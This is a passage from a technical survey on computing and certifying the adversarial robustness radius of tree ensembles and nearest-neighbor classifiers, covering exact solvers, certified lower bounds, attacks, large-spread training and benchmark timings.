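The program has a 0/1 variable for each threshold: p₁ is 1 if x₁ < 1, p₂ is 1 if x₁ < 2, and p₃ is 1 if x₂ < 1. It also has a variable zᵢ for each leaf, which is 1 if the altered input reaches leaf i. The constraints are:

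- *The thresholds are consistent:* p₁ ≤ p₂, because any number below 1 is also below 2.
- *The input reaches one leaf:* z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ = 1.
- *The leaf matches the thresholds:* z₁ + z₂ = p₂, z₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − z₂ and z₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − z₄.
- *The label changes:* −2z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + 2z₄ ≥ 0.

(The paper's own version of the last constraint gives leaf 3 the value −1, which contradicts its figure but does not affect the answer.)

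The distance depends only on the threshold variables. The first feature can stay at 0, move to 1 or move to 2, at a squared cost of 0, 1 or 4, and bringing the second feature from 3 down to 1 costs 4. The squared ℓ2 distance is therefore

4 − 3p₂ − p₁ + 4p₃

The minimum, and therefore the radius, is 1. It occurs at p₂ = 1 and p₁ = p₃ = 0, which leads to leaf 2, and the nearest accepted input is (1, 3). For ℓ0, the objective is 1 − p₁ + p₃. For ℓ∞, the program minimizes one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to each feature.

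Each tree in an ensemble has its own leaf variables, but all the trees share the threshold variables, so the chosen leaves must be consistent with a single input. The program's size is proportional to the size of the ensemble. For example, 1,000 trees of depth 4 need up to 15,000 threshold variables and 16,000 leaf variables.

A solver first lets the 0/1 variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into an easy linear program. The minimum of this relaxed program is a certified lower bound on the radius, but it may be far below the true value. In the toy example with ℓ0, setting p₁ = p₂ = 5/7, p₃ = 0, z₁ = 3/7 and z₂ = z₄ = 2/7 satisfies every constraint and gives a distance of 2/7, whereas the true radius is 1. The solver then picks a variable and tries both of its values. If p₁ = 1, the constraints force z₁ = 1 and the label cannot change. If p₁ = 0, the distance is at least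 1, and leaf 2 achieves it. One split solves this example, but a large ensemble may need exponentially many. The solver doesn't need to split on the leaf variables, because fixing the threshold variables fixes them too.

### Boosted trees compared with other models

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the program on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a collection of digit images. They compared seven models: two linear classifiers, an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, a random forest of 80 trees, a model built from 60 linear classifiers, a neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. The test inputs were 100 images that all seven classified correctly.

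The two tree ensembles were the least robust in every norm tested (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), although they were among the most accurate. The solver computed exact radii for five of the models. For the neural network and the nonlinear support vector machine, the researchers had only upper bounds from attacks, so their true radii may be smaller than the reported values.

They then trained a hardened ensemble of 1,000 trees. At each round of boosting, they added altered training images on which the current model did poorly, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so they instead ran it for an hour, starting from the result of a fast attack, and reported the best altered image it had found.

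By this measure, the hardened model was the most robust in ℓ0, although its true radii may be smaller. In the other three norms, attacks on it succeeded at much smaller distances than the exact radii of the original boosted trees. Hardening the model against changes to a few pixels made it more vulnerable to small changes across many pixels.

### Leaves as boxes and ensembles as graphs

Chen and colleagues compute the radius of a single tree by measuring the distance to each leaf's box, and they extend this idea to ensembles. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so it lies in the intersection of those leaves' boxes. Given a choice of one leaf per tree, some input reaches all of them exactly when their boxes have a point in common.

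Checking the boxes two at a time is enough to establish that they all share a common region. On a single feature, each box is an interval. If every two intervals overlap, the largest left end is smaller than every right end, so all the intervals share the points just above that left end. The same holds for each feature, and the shared intervals together form a box that lies inside all the original boxes.

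This turns the problem into a graph search. Each leaf is a node, and two leaves from different trees are linked if their boxes overlap. With K trees, the possible choices of leaves are the cliques of K nodes, one from each tree. To answer the distance question under ℓ∞, one deletes every leaf whose box is farther than ε from x and checks whether the leaf values in any remaining clique add up to a different label.

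The deletion step relies on the ℓ∞ ball itself being a box. Suppose x is the origin, one leaf requires x₁ ≥ 3, and another requires x₂ ≥ 4. Both leaves are within distance 4 of x. Their intersection is also at distance 4 in ℓ∞, but at distance 5 in ℓ2, so under ℓ2 a solver must also measure the distance to the intersection.

Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification of an ensemble of K trees over d features, with at most n leaves per tree, takes time proportional to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. This running time is polynomial when the number of features is fixed, even if the number of trees grows.

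An ensemble of K trees with at most n leaves each has fewer than Kn thresholds. These divide each feature's range into at most Kn intervals, and so divide a space of d features into at most (Kn)ᵈ cells. The label is constant on each cell, so the radius in any ℓp norm is the distance to the nearest cell with the other label. With 100 trees of 32 leaves, there are at most about 10 million cells for two features. For ten features the bound is about 10³⁵, which is too large to be useful in practice.

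### Certified lower bounds from merging trees

For larger problems, Chen and colleagues bound the score instead of searching all the cliques. If the ensemble rejects x, they add up the highest leaf value that inputs within ε of x can reach in each tree. No input within ε can score above this sum, so if the sum is negative, ε is a certified lower bound on the radius.

The bound is loose because the best leaves of different trees may be incompatible. For example, one tree may output 3 if x₁ > 5 and −4 otherwise, while another outputs −4 if x₁ > 5 and 3 otherwise. The separate maxima add up to 6, but every input scores −1.

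The algorithm tightens the bound by merging trees in small groups. It lists all compatible combinations of leaves within a group and treats each combination as one leaf of a larger tree. The new leaf's box is the intersection of the original leaves' boxes, and its value is the sum of their values. Merging the two trees above gives two combinations, both worth −1. Repeating this level by level tightens the bound until a single tree remains and the bound is exact. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so in practice the algorithm stops after a few levels. A ten-step bisection on ε finds the largest distance the algorithm can certify.

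The following averages are for ordinary boosted trees under ℓ∞, with features scaled to [0, 1]. Webspam is a collection of web pages, and HIGGS contains simulated particle collisions.

| Dataset | Trees and depth | Exact radius | Solver time | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, depth 6 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 1,000, depth 4 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.59 s |
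| Webspam | 100, depth 8 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 200 per class, depth 8 | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s |
| HIGGS | 300, depth 8 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

Across nine datasets, each with one ordinary and one robustly trained model, the average certified bound was between 66% and 100% of the average radius. The method was 3 to about 3,200 times faster than the exact solver. The relaxed linear program did much worse. On HIGGS, it took 50 minutes and gave a bound of 0.00035, an eighth of the true radius.

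### An attack that changes one leaf at a time

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient of the score, but a tree ensemble's score is constant within each cell of the input space and jumps at the cell's edges. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents an attack that searches over combinations of leaves instead.

The attack starts from an input with the other label and records the leaf that input reaches in each tree. It then considers every compatible combination of leaves that differs from the current one in only one tree and still has the other label, and moves to the one whose box is closest to x. It repeats this step until no such change brings it closer to x. To avoid getting stuck in local minima, the attack uses 20 random starting points and occasional random jumps.

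Each step needs to consider only some of the trees, because the current point lies on the edge of its box nearest to x, and getting closer requires changing a tree that contributes to that edge. On MNIST, a step examines about 368 combinations on average, and the search stops after about 159 steps.

Changing one leaf can move several features at once, which helps the search find closer adversarial examples. In a simplified comparison on MNIST under ℓ2, the average distance was 0.108 for a search that changed one leaf at a time and 0.229 for one that moved one feature at a time.

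On ordinary boosted trees under ℓ∞, the full attack's average distance was 1.00 to 2.15 times the exact radius, depending on the dataset. On HIGGS it matched the exact solver to the reported precision and took 0.036 seconds, compared with the solver's 52 minutes. On MNIST its distance was about twice the radius, while three other attacks overestimated the radius by factors of 4, 8 and 14.

Zhang and colleagues attacked the models that Chen and colleagues had certified, so the two methods together bound the radius from above and below. The average lower and upper ℓ∞ bounds are 0.0022 and 0.004 on HIGGS, and 0.011 and 0.029 on MNIST, though the test inputs differ somewhat between the papers. The gap can be far wider in other norms. Under ℓ1 on MNIST, Wang and colleagues' extension of the merging method certified an average of 0.013 and the attack found 0.341, while the exact radius was 0.207.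 Most of this gap comes from the lower bound, which is 16 times too small.

### A search that tightens both bounds

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, obtain both bounds from one algorithm, Veritas. For a rejected input x and a distance δ, it searches for the highest score of any input within δ of x.

Veritas chooses leaves one tree at a time. It gives each partial choice an optimistic score, which is the sum of the chosen leaf values plus, for every remaining tree, the highest value among the leaves compatible with the choice so far. It always extends the partial choice with the highest score. In the two-tree example above, the score starts at 6. If Veritas chooses the leaf worth 3 in the first tree, the only compatible leaf in the second is worth −4, so the score falls to −1.

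No input within δ can score higher than the highest optimistic score on the list. Once that score is negative, δ is a certified lower bound on the radius. To find actual inputs early, Veritas also runs the search with less weight on the remaining trees, which favors nearly complete choices. A complete choice with a score of at least zero corresponds to an input with the other label, so δ is an upper bound on the radius. Veritas can stop at any time and return the bounds it has.

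Devos and colleagues tested it on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5, allowing ten seconds for each bound. In 99% of 1,260 searches, it proved its distance optimal to within one step of pixel brightness. It reached the merging method's bounds faster than that method did in 98% of the comparisons, and over 1,000 times faster in 59%.

These searches look for an altered image on which another digit's score overtakes that of the predicted digit. With ten classes, a third digit may score higher than both, so the altered image may not get the intended label. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that naively reducing a multi-class problem to such pairwise comparisons can give incorrect results.

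Finding the highest score is harder over larger search regions. Devos and colleagues also tried to find the highest score of ensembles of 25 to 500 trees over random regions, some covering nearly the whole input space. Veritas often ended with a gap between its upper and lower bounds, and the gap tended to grow with the number and depth of the trees.

### What exact solvers can do in 2026

Most of these timings are from 2016 to 2020. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extensive recent comparison of exact solvers. It also introduces a formulation in constraint programming, a technique that repeatedly removes values that can no longer be part of a solution. The formulation uses one variable per numerical feature, for the interval the feature falls into, instead of a 0/1 variable for every threshold.

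They compared it with OCEAN, a mixed-integer program that Parmentier and Vidal published in 2021, and with two methods based on logical satisfiability. The benchmark had ten tabular datasets with at most 59 features, and each solver had 15 minutes per input. On ensembles of 100 trees with depth up to 5, constraint programming and OCEAN both proved their answers optimal for more than 99% of the inputs. This held for boosted trees and for two kinds of random forest.

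For forests that average the trees' class scores, the median time per input ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across datasets with constraint programming, and from 5.8 to 62 seconds with OCEAN. These figures are for ℓ1. Constraint programming was also faster under ℓ0 and ℓ2, with an especially large lead under ℓ2, where OCEAN has to solve a quadratic program. (Kantchelian and colleagues' program stays linear under ℓ2 because the squared distances are fixed coefficients.)

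The best solver depends on how the ensemble combines its trees' outputs. If every tree casts one vote, the condition on the label is a simple count, and a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many weighted logical conditions as possible, was usually fastest. If the trees contribute numerical scores, translating their sum into logic produces very large formulas, and the MaxSAT solver was much slower than other solvers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) repeats these recommendations.

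"Exact" here means exact up to a small numerical tolerance. The constraint program multiplies scores by a billion, rounds them to whole numbers, and requires the new class to win by at least 10⁻⁷.

Exact answers for 100 trees of depth 5 on tabular data are thus routine. Khouna and colleagues also tested ensembles of up to 500 trees of depth 5 and up to 100 trees of depth 8. Constraint programming slowed much less than OCEAN as boosted ensembles grew. There is no single size at which exact solving stops working. Years earlier, an integer program solved 1,000 trees of depth 4 in half a minute but needed an hour for 300 trees of depth 8. The 2026 benchmark does not include those models, so it does not show how long they would take now.

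### Computing all the regions in advance

An organization that has to explain thousands of decisions from one model can do most of the computation once. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) converts the ensemble into an equivalent list of non-overlapping boxes, each with one label. The radius is then the distance to the nearest box with the other label, as for a single tree. To avoid measuring every distance, the algorithm groups nearby boxes inside larger ones and skips any group that is farther away than the nearest box found so far.

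On a diabetes dataset with 8 features and a forest of 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN took 43 seconds per input. The new method took about 8 minutes for preparation and then 32 milliseconds per input, so its total time was lower than OCEAN's after about 11 inputs. On breast cancer data, where OCEAN took only 1.1 seconds per input, the new method needed about 500 inputs to make up for its preparation time.

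The same test shows that heuristics can give people poor explanations or none at all. One popular method found no valid change for 41% to 93% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. Another returned changes that were up to 4.8 times as large as necessary on average.

The number of boxes can grow exponentially, so extracting them in advance does not avoid the hardness theorem. Extraction was already the main bottleneck on the datasets tested, which had 7 to 23 features.

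### Does worst-case hardness matter for trained ensembles?

The hardness theorem may have little bearing on practice, since nobody trains an ensemble to encode a logical formula, and the solver runs support this view for many models. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) likewise describes exact verification as generally possible for tree models, although it requires a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

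But trained models vary greatly in difficulty, even when they are the same size. Zhang and colleagues ran Kantchelian and colleagues' program on three kinds of ensemble. In each row below, the forest and the ordinary boosted model have the same number of trees and maximum depth. The times are averages per input under ℓ∞.

| Dataset | Random forest | Boosted trees | Robustly trained boosted trees |
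|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.34 s | 29 s | 177 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 21 s | 375 s | 20 min |
| Fashion-MNIST | 34 s | 15 min | 74 min |
| Forest cover type | 72 s | 10 min | 14 min |
| HIGGS | 21 s | 52 min | 73 min |

The forests were much easier to solve but less accurate. On HIGGS, the forest classified 70.2% of test inputs correctly, and the ordinary boosted trees 76.0%.

Robust models may take longer partly because their radii are larger. If a tiny change alters the label, the solver only has to rule out a small neighborhood, in which most trees have few reachable leaves. On the ten-digit MNIST task, robust training raised the average radius from 0.014 to 0.270. Larger radii cannot be the whole explanation, since the forest for 2 vs. 6 had a larger radius than the ordinary boosted trees but took about a hundredth of the time. On two small datasets, robust training made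 the solver faster.

The objection therefore holds for small and medium-sized ensembles on tabular data, and for many random forests. It is weakest for large boosted ensembles trained to be robust, whose owners most want a guarantee. It also depends on the developer not trying to obstruct the analysis. An auditor who receives an ensemble from an uncooperative developer cannot rule out that some of its trees encode a hard formula.

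A constraint programming or integer programming solver that runs out of time can still report the best altered input found so far and a lower bound on the robustness radius. Dividing that input's distance from the original by the lower bound gives the largest factor by which the distance can overestimate the radius. The hardness theorem does not apply to ensembles of a suitably restricted shape, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) proposes training only such ensembles.

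## Tree ensembles trained to make the radius easy to compute

Tree ensembles are hard to analyze because their trees share features. A change that flips one tree's vote may undo the change needed to flip another's, so an attacker has to search for a single input that flips many votes at once. The training method in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* prevents these conflicts by keeping thresholds on the same feature in different trees so far apart that a small change to one feature can affect at most one tree.

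### The large-spread condition

Let k be the attack budget, meaning the largest change that the developer wants to guard against. The spread of an ensemble is the smallest gap |v − v′| between a threshold v in one tree and a threshold v′ on the same feature in another tree. The ensemble is large-spread for budget k if

spread > 2k

Thresholds within a single tree can be as close together as they like. If no two trees share a feature, the spread is infinite.

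The factor of 2 is there because a feature can move in either direction. A change of size at most k in an ℓp norm moves each feature by at most k, so a feature can cross only thresholds within k of its starting value. Two such thresholds are at most 2k apart, so in a large-spread ensemble they must belong to the same tree.

Under ℓ0, a changed feature can move any distance, so the condition must be stricter and require that no two trees share a feature.

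The paper illustrates the conflict with three trees, a budget of 2 and an input with x₁ = 11. One tree changes its vote if x₁ falls to 10, and another if x₁ rises above 12. An attacker can flip either tree but not both, and cannot reach the third tree's threshold of 17. The majority vote therefore does not change, even though two of the three trees can be flipped individually.

In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees do combine. Take x = (50, 50, 50), a budget of 20 and three trees that all accept x:

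| Tree | Rejects if | Smallest change that flips it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≤ 41 | lower x₁ by 9 | 9 |
| 2 | x₂ > 62 or x₁ > 90 | raise x₂ by 12 | 12 |
| 3 | x₃ ≤ 34 or x₂ ≤ 20 | lower x₃ by 16 | 16 |

Trees 1 and 2 both split on the first feature, at thresholds 49 apart. Trees 2 and 3 both split on the second, at thresholds 42 apart. Both gaps exceed 40, so the ensemble is large-spread.

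Two rejections decide the vote, and trees 1 and 2 need the smallest changes to reject. Their combined change is (−9, 12, 0). Lowering x₁ to 41 does not affect tree 2's test of whether x₁ > 90, and raising x₂ past 62 does not affect tree 3. The combined change has size 12 in ℓ∞ and √(81 + 144) = 15 in ℓ2, and these are the exact radii. In ℓ1 its size is 21, which exceeds the budget of 20, so no input within that distance gets the other label.

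No other attack of size at most k can do better. If such an attack flips several trees, it must cross thresholds in each of them, and it uses different features for each tree. The part that flips a given tree is at least as large as the smallest change that flips that tree alone.

### Verifying a majority vote

For an odd number m of trees with N nodes in total, the algorithm answers the distance question for budget k as follows:

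1. Traverse each tree once to find the distance from x to its nearest leaf with the other label. A tree that already votes for the other label has distance zero.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 of these distances are at most k, the label cannot change.
3. Otherwise, sort the distances and combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest. For ℓ∞ take the largest of them, for ℓ0 add them up, and for other norms add their p-th powers and take the p-th root.
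4. The label can change within the budget exactly when the result is at most k.

If the result is at most k, it is the robustness radius. If not, k is a certified lower bound.

The running time is proportional to N + m log m. An ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes but up to 10¹⁸² ways to choose one leaf per tree.

The features still share a single perturbation budget, which made the radius hard to compute for sums of stumps. Here the shared budget causes no difficulty because every tree has one vote. Each flip helps the attacker equally, so it is always best to flip the trees that require the smallest perturbations.

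### Boosted trees

In a boosted ensemble, the trees contribute scores of different sizes. Calzavara and colleagues show that an attack on a large-spread boosted ensemble still splits into separate attacks on its trees, but the attacker has to choose among them by weighing the size of each change to the input against its effect on the ensemble's score. How hard it is to find the best choice depends on the norm.

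Under ℓ∞, the attacker can move the input to any leaf within distance k in each tree, regardless of which leaves it reaches in the other trees. The algorithm therefore picks the most damaging of these leaves in each tree and adds up their effects, in time proportional to N.

*Under ℓ0*, an algorithm goes through the trees one at a time and builds a table of the largest score change achievable with each number of changed features. This takes time at most proportional to N times k, and k never needs to exceed the number of features, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Calzavara and colleagues state that this case is NP-hard, which cannot be right unless P = NP. Their reduction does not run in polynomial time, because it turns a number s into a tree with s splits, and a 30-digit number would need a tree with about 10³⁰ nodes.

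*For every p strictly between 0 and ∞*, the problem is NP-hard. The knapsack reduction for sums of stumps proves this, because it gives every stump its own feature and so builds a large-spread ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues' proof for ℓ1 reduces from subset sum. Each number s becomes a stump on its own feature, and moving that feature by slightly less than s raises the score by s. The attacker must raise the score by at least G while moving the features by at most G in total. The chosen numbers must therefore add up to at least G. They cannot add up to G + 1 or more, because the total movement is less than 1 below their sum. The attack can therefore succeed exactly when some of the numbers sum to G.

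Even in these hard cases, any radius up to the budget k can be approximated within a factor of 1 + ε in polynomial time. Choosing one leaf per tree from those within distance k of x is the same multiple-choice knapsack problem as for sums of stumps, with trees in place of features, so the same rounding scheme works. For unrestricted boosted trees, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves this approximation unless P = NP.

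### Training

One could train an ordinary random forest and keep only trees that are compatible with one another, but *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* proves that finding a compatible subset of a given size is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from the clique problem. It turns each vertex of the graph into a tree, and each pair of vertices not joined by an edge into a feature that both of their trees test at the same threshold. Two trees are compatible exactly when an edge joins their vertices.

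Pruning alone also failed in practice. In the forests the researchers trained, any two trees already violated the condition, because the trees kept reusing the same important features and often the same thresholds. The training method therefore moves thresholds as well:

- Train a random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and pick one tree at random.
- Repeatedly add the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features.
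- Push conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts comparable to k. This can create new conflicts, so repeat it for up to 100 or 500 rounds, and discard the new tree if conflicts remain.

If this doesn't produce enough trees, the developer can divide the features into groups and train a smaller forest on each group. Forests from different groups cannot conflict, but each forest uses only some of the features.

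Boosting allows a simpler method because it builds its trees one after another. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, so that once a tree uses a threshold, later trees cannot use any threshold on the same feature within 2k of it. Training may run out of permitted splits and stop early.

### Accuracy and robustness

The table shows results for the largest ℓ∞ budget tested on each dataset. An input counts as robust if the model classifies it correctly and no change within the budget changes the predicted label. Some results are ranges because a general solver ran out of time on some inputs. The Fashion-MNIST task is to distinguish T-shirts from dresses, and REWEMA is a malware detection dataset.

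| Dataset and model | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, forest | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6, forest | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA, forest | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam, forest | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, boosted | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
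| MNIST 2 vs. 6, boosted | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| Webspam, boosted | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

The forests lost a lot of accuracy on the two security datasets. On REWEMA, the error rate rose from 2% to 12%, which is a large increase for a malware detector, although the 2023 paper calls the loss of accuracy acceptable. Boosted trees lost no accuracy under ℓ∞ and at most 3 percentage points under ℓ0 and ℓ1.

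With 101 trees and a budget of 0.0006 on Webspam, the large-spread forest reached 85% accuracy and a large-spread boosted ensemble reached 97%. Most of the forests' loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from how they were trained rather than from the large-spread condition. Each boosted tree learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones within the permitted splits, whereas the forest method shifts thresholds after training.

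The gains in robustness are a side effect, and they are less certain for boosted trees than for forests. On Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, the ordinary boosted model may be as robust as the large-spread one, since the solver could not determine whether enough inputs were robust to tell. The clearest gain was on MNIST when an attacker could change any three pixels, where 96% of inputs were robust for the large-spread model and 23–65% for the ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST with an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, the large-spread model was less robust, at 66% of inputs compared with 72% for the ordinary one.

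### Verification time

On MNIST, the special-purpose algorithm verified a large-spread forest of 101 trees on the test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. With limits of one minute and 64 GB per image, the general solver SILVA took about four hours on an ordinary forest of the same size and failed on 190 images. With a ten-minute limit, it still failed on 166.

For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues timed 500 inputs on models of equal size. Under the largest ℓ∞ budget, their algorithm took 4 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, while SILVA took 3,448. Under ℓ0 on Webspam, their algorithm took 2 seconds, while Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program took 902. But on MNIST under ℓ∞, SILVA was at least as fast, and the researchers could not explain why that model was so easy to verify.

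These comparisons run the special algorithm on a large-spread ensemble and the general solver on an ordinary one, so they measure the combined gain from changing both the model and the algorithm. They do not show how quickly a general solver would handle the large-spread ensemble, and they predate the fastest constraint programming solver. The advantage should still grow with the size of the model. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found that solving time for ordinary ensembles grew exponentially with the depth and number of trees, or as a large power of them. In Calzavara and colleagues' scaling test, the speedup rose from about 10 times to over 400 times as the ensembles grew to 125 trees.

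Training takes longer than verification but happens only once. Forests of up to 75 trees took less than two and a half minutes to train. The slowest case, 101 trees on Webspam with the largest budget, took half an hour.

Calzavara and colleagues also trained large-spread models to detect spam accounts and spam links on Twitter, where some features are much cheaper for a spammer to change than others. One test measures how far the score can fall if the spammer changes all the cheap features at will. The fall stayed within the permitted limit for every test input, and checking all 63,401 links took 8 seconds. The models lost at most 2 percentage points of accuracy across the three properties tested.

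Another of these properties limits the effect of changing a single feature that is easy for an attacker to change. Checking it for a given input is easy even without the large-spread condition, because one can try every interval between that feature's thresholds. But Ahmad et al. (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, prove that for ordinary ensembles it is NP-hard to verify feature sensitivity, which means deciding whether there is any input for which such a change matters. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) still uses symbolic methods for these ensembles.

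### What the budget limits

A developer has to choose the budget before training. The resulting ensemble is also large-spread for every smaller budget, but a larger budget may require a new model.

With a larger budget, fewer trees can have thresholds on the same feature. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.015, at most 34 trees can use it. A budget of 0.270, the average radius of the robustly trained model for ten-digit MNIST, would allow at most two trees per feature. For yes-or-no features and a budget of one change, no two trees can share a feature.

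For distances of half the spread or more, the problem can be as hard as for unrestricted ensembles. To see this, take the majority-vote version of the 3-SAT construction, with m clauses and n variables, and modify it as follows:

- Give each clause tree its own thresholds, all strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, so that no two trees use the same threshold for a variable.
- For each variable, add a tree that votes "no" if the feature lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and "yes" otherwise.
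- Add constant trees until there are m + n − 1 that always vote "no".

The majority vote is now "yes" only if every clause tree and every new tree votes "yes". All features must then lie outside the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, and outside that gap the clause trees agree on which variables are true. The ensemble therefore accepts some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

This ensemble has a positive spread, so the fast algorithm works for small enough budgets. The existence question is still NP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius within any finite factor at all distances unless P = NP.

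## The single nearest neighbor

A 1-NN classifier assigns each input the label of the closest training point. Even deciding whether any input gets a different label from the given one is hard for tree ensembles, but it is easy for 1-NN. Every training point is its own closest neighbor, so both labels occur if the training data contains both and no two points with different labels coincide.

Call the training points that share x's predicted label same-class points, and the others opposite points. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest same-class point and D the distance to the nearest opposite point. Moving x to that opposite point changes the label, so the radius is at most D. A lower bound follows from the triangle inequality. Moving x by t changes its distance to any training point by at most t, so no opposite point can become the closest until D − t ≤ d + t. Therefore

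(D − d)/2 ≤ radius ≤ D

This holds in every norm, provided the classifier uses the same norm that measures the change. If D is at least 2d, the lower bound is at least D/4, so D approximates the radius within a factor of 4. The radius can be hard to approximate only for inputs that are almost as close to the other class as to their own, and how hard depends on the distance the classifier uses.

### Euclidean distance

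Start with one same-class point a and one opposite point b. After a change δ, the input is at least as close to b as to a if

‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖²

Expanding both sides produces a term ‖δ‖² on each, and these cancel. What remains is a linear condition on δ:

δ·(b − a) ≥ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / 2

A Euclidean 1-NN classifier with two training points is therefore a linear classifier, whose boundary runs halfway between them. The distance formula for linear classifiers gives

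radius = (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖)

For example, take x = 0, a = 1 and b = −3 on a line. The formula gives (9 − 1)/(2 · 4) = 1, which is the distance from x to the midpoint of a and b at −1.

With more training points, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, solve one problem for each opposite point b:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to the linear condition above for every same-class point a

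The point b does not have to be closer than the other opposite points, because the label changes whichever of them is closest. Minimizing ‖δ‖₂ is equivalent to minimizing its square, so each problem is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. The radius is the smallest of the minimum values of ‖δ‖₂ across these problems.

Simpler methods can overestimate the radius. Wang and colleagues correct an earlier claim by Sitawarin and Wagner that the smallest change always points straight at some training point. Suppose x is the origin, a = (100, −1) and b = (100, 2). The boundary is the line x₂ = 0.5, so the radius is 0.5, but an attack that moves straight toward b crosses the boundary only at (25, 0.5). Moving a and b further to the right makes the change this attack finds arbitrarily large, while the radius stays at 0.5.

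Measuring the distance to each halfway boundary separately can also give the wrong radius. Let x be the origin again, with same-class points (0, 2) and (0, −2) and an opposite point b = (4, 0). The two-point formula gives 12/(2√20) ≈ 1.34 for each same-class point. But the point nearest to x that is equidistant from b and (0, 2) is (1.2, −0.6), which is closer to (0, −2) than to either of them and so keeps the same class as x. The radius is 1.5, attained at (1.5, 0), where the two boundaries meet.

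The inputs closer to b than to any same-class point form a convex polyhedron. Its number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features, but a quadratic program finds the nearest point in it without listing the corners.

### Lower bounds and pruning

In the last example, the two conditions on δ are 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ ≥ 6 and 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 6. Adding them gives 8δ₁ ≥ 12, so every successful change has size at least 1.5, which proves that 1.5 is optimal.

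The same method works with any number of same-class points. Multiplying each condition by a nonnegative weight and adding the results gives a single linear condition, which the distance formula turns into a certified lower bound for b. Finding the weights that give the largest bound is the dual of the quadratic program, and the best weights give exactly the program's minimum. A certified lower bound on the radius is the smallest of these bounds over all opposite points, so it requires weights for every opposite point. An upper bound requires only one successful change, found with any opposite point.

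The easiest choice to compute puts all the weight on one same-class point, which gives the two-point formula again. For each b, we take the formula's largest value over the same-class points, and the bound is the smallest of these values over all b. We can compute it without solving an optimization problem.

The two-point formula also speeds up the exact computation:

1. Sort the opposite points by their distance from x, and solve the quadratic program for the closest.
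2. Skip every later opposite point whose two-point lower bound exceeds the smallest change found so far.
3. For each remaining one, drop the same-class points that are too far away to matter, and adjust the weights one at a time until they are optimal.

The last step is fast because few weights end up nonzero. In 100 quadratic programs on MNIST, which averaged about 7,600 same-class points each, the solutions averaged about 50 nonzero weights.

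An MNIST image has about 54,000 opposite points, but the algorithm solved an average of only 2.5 quadratic programs per image, compared with 25 without the sorting. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset, and the total time for MNIST.

| Method | Result | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Time, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point formula | lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 s |
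| All quadratic programs, with pruning | exact radius | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 s |
| Ten closest opposite points only | upper bound | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 s |
| Closest opposite point only | upper bound | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 s |
| Attack on a smoothed version of the classifier | upper bound | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 s |
| Straight line towards an opposite point, best of ten | upper bound | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 s |
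| Straight line towards the mean of another class | upper bound | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 s |

The average lower bound is 92% of the average radius on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST. Solving the program only for the closest opposite point gives an average within 3% of the average radius on both datasets.

### Other norms and learned distances

The norm that measures the change δ can differ from the distance the classifier uses to find neighbors. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, the conditions on δ are linear whichever norm we use. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes, each opposite point then requires a linear program instead of a quadratic one, so we can still compute the radius in polynomial time.

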